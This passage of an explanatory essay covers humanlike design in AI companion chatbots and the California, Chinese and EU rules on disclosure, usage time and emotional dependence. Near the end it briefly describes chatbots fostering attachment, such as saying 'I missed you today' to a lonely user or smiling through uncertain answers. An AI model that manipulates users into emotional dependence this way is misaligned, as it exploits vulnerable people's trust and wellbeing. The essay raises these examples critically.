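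Díaz and colleagues call anthropomorphism a hazard, meaning a condition that can lead to harm, and contrast this with calls to minimise it. Treating it as a hazard leaves room for safeguards that reduce harm without removing the feature, like a guard on a hot stove. A company taking this approach would first identify which features could cause which harms to which users. The researchers acknowledge that the field doesn't yet understand those connections well enough to choose effective measures.

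The focus groups can't show how companion app designers weigh attachment against profit. Only four participants had worked on training models, and another five worked for organisations with their own generative AI products. The discussions also took place well before animated companions such as Ani appeared.

### What the rules require

California, China and the European Union now have rules that affect these interfaces. California passed SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) and SB 1119 (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The law firm City-Yuwa translated China's measures into Japanese (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The EU's requirements are in Article 50 of its AI Act.

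| Rule | Status | Notice that it is AI | Use time | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Signed 13 October 2025 | If a reasonable person would be misled, and always for known minors | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Suicide protocol; no sexually explicit images for minors |
| California, SB 1119 | Signed 10 September 2026; most duties start 1 July 2027 | Repeated notices for children | Default limits for children of one hour a session and two hours a day | No claims to children of being conscious, emotional or human |
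| China, anthropomorphic AI | In force since 15 July 2026 | For everyone, with pop-ups at signs of dependence | Reminder after every two hours of continuous use | No pandering that induces dependence; no virtual partners for minors |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | In force since 2 August 2026 | By the first interaction | None | Labels on AI-generated content |

None of these rules limits how realistic a face may look, but appearance can matter indirectly in California. A lifelike avatar on a video call could mislead a reasonable person into thinking it is human, which would trigger the notice under SB 243, while an orb speaking the same words might not.

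SB 1119 could reach further because it requires companies to assess the risks that a chatbot's design poses to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. A company that found its realistic avatar was harming children might have to change it. But the rule against claiming emotion covers only claims, so a chatbot that may not tell a child it is sad might still have an avatar that cries, unless the risk assessment identified this as a problem.

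*California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and that OpenAI supported it. The law replaces SB 243's special duties for minors. Only a parent can change the time limits, and a company that doesn't determine its users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone. Otherwise, adults receive much less protection. According to an official analysis by the California Legislature, SB 243 once included reminders every three hours for all users, but amendments removed them for anyone not known to be a minor.

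Whether China's measures cover a service depends on what it does for people emotionally. They apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, whether through text, images, sound or video. A text-only companion is therefore covered, while a photographic avatar that only handles customer service is exempt. Supporters of the fourth view would recommend something close to this.

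All users get the two-hour reminder, which concerns time. Users who show signs of excessive dependence also get pop-ups stating that AI generated the conversation. These users may include the people Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear such messages could hurt. Another rule, which forbids services from continuing a conversation when a user asks to leave, carries less of this risk.

A separate Chinese draft comes closest to regulating appearance, though it would require a label without requiring a plainer figure. Tang (2026), in *Digital Human Information Services Regulated*, reports that the draft defines digital humans as virtual figures that simulate human looks. According to China Daily, they would have to carry a prominent label whenever they are on screen. Huang, a lawyer, includes cartoon figures as well as likenesses of real people in the guide *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, so the label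 may not depend on realism. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records that the consultation closed on 6 May 2026 and lists no adoption.

The EU's rules mainly require disclosure. Article 50 covers interactive AI, synthetic content, emotion recognition and deepfakes, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) presents these duties as a way to reduce deception and manipulation. The law firm Stephenson Harwood says the notice must be clear, accessible and given no later than the first interaction. But users who already know their companion is an AI learn nothing new from it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq, whereas the largest fine in China's measures is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000).

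### The case for humanlike design

Some humanlike features make a system accessible to more people. A voice is useful to someone who can't see a screen or has trouble typing or reading, and a face with accurate lip movements may help someone who is hard of hearing to follow speech. These are good reasons to offer a voice or a face, but they don't justify every persona that comes with one, such as a flirtatious one.

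Human signals can also communicate quickly. Díaz and colleagues mention a login form that shakes like a head when someone enters the wrong password. People read simple cartoon faces quickly, so a puzzled one could show users, before they read a word, that a chatbot hasn't understood. The expression would have to reflect what the system had registered, because a face that smiled through every answer wouldn't help users decide which ones to check.

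Comfort is harder to assess, because warmth that helps a user in the short term may deepen their attachment over time. China's measures prohibit services from encouraging emotional dependence, but also encourage the use of these systems as company for older people. When a user shows extreme distress, the service must respond with calming words and encourage them to seek help, which would be hard for a company that had removed all sympathetic language.

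A chatbot can express sympathy without claiming to have feelings. The one in the failed-interview example could drop "I'm sorry" and write only, "That sounds discouraging. Shall we go through the questions that tripped you up?" This still acknowledges the user's disappointment and offers help. "I missed you today" would be much harder to defend, because it gives a lonely person a reason to come back for the chatbot's sake.
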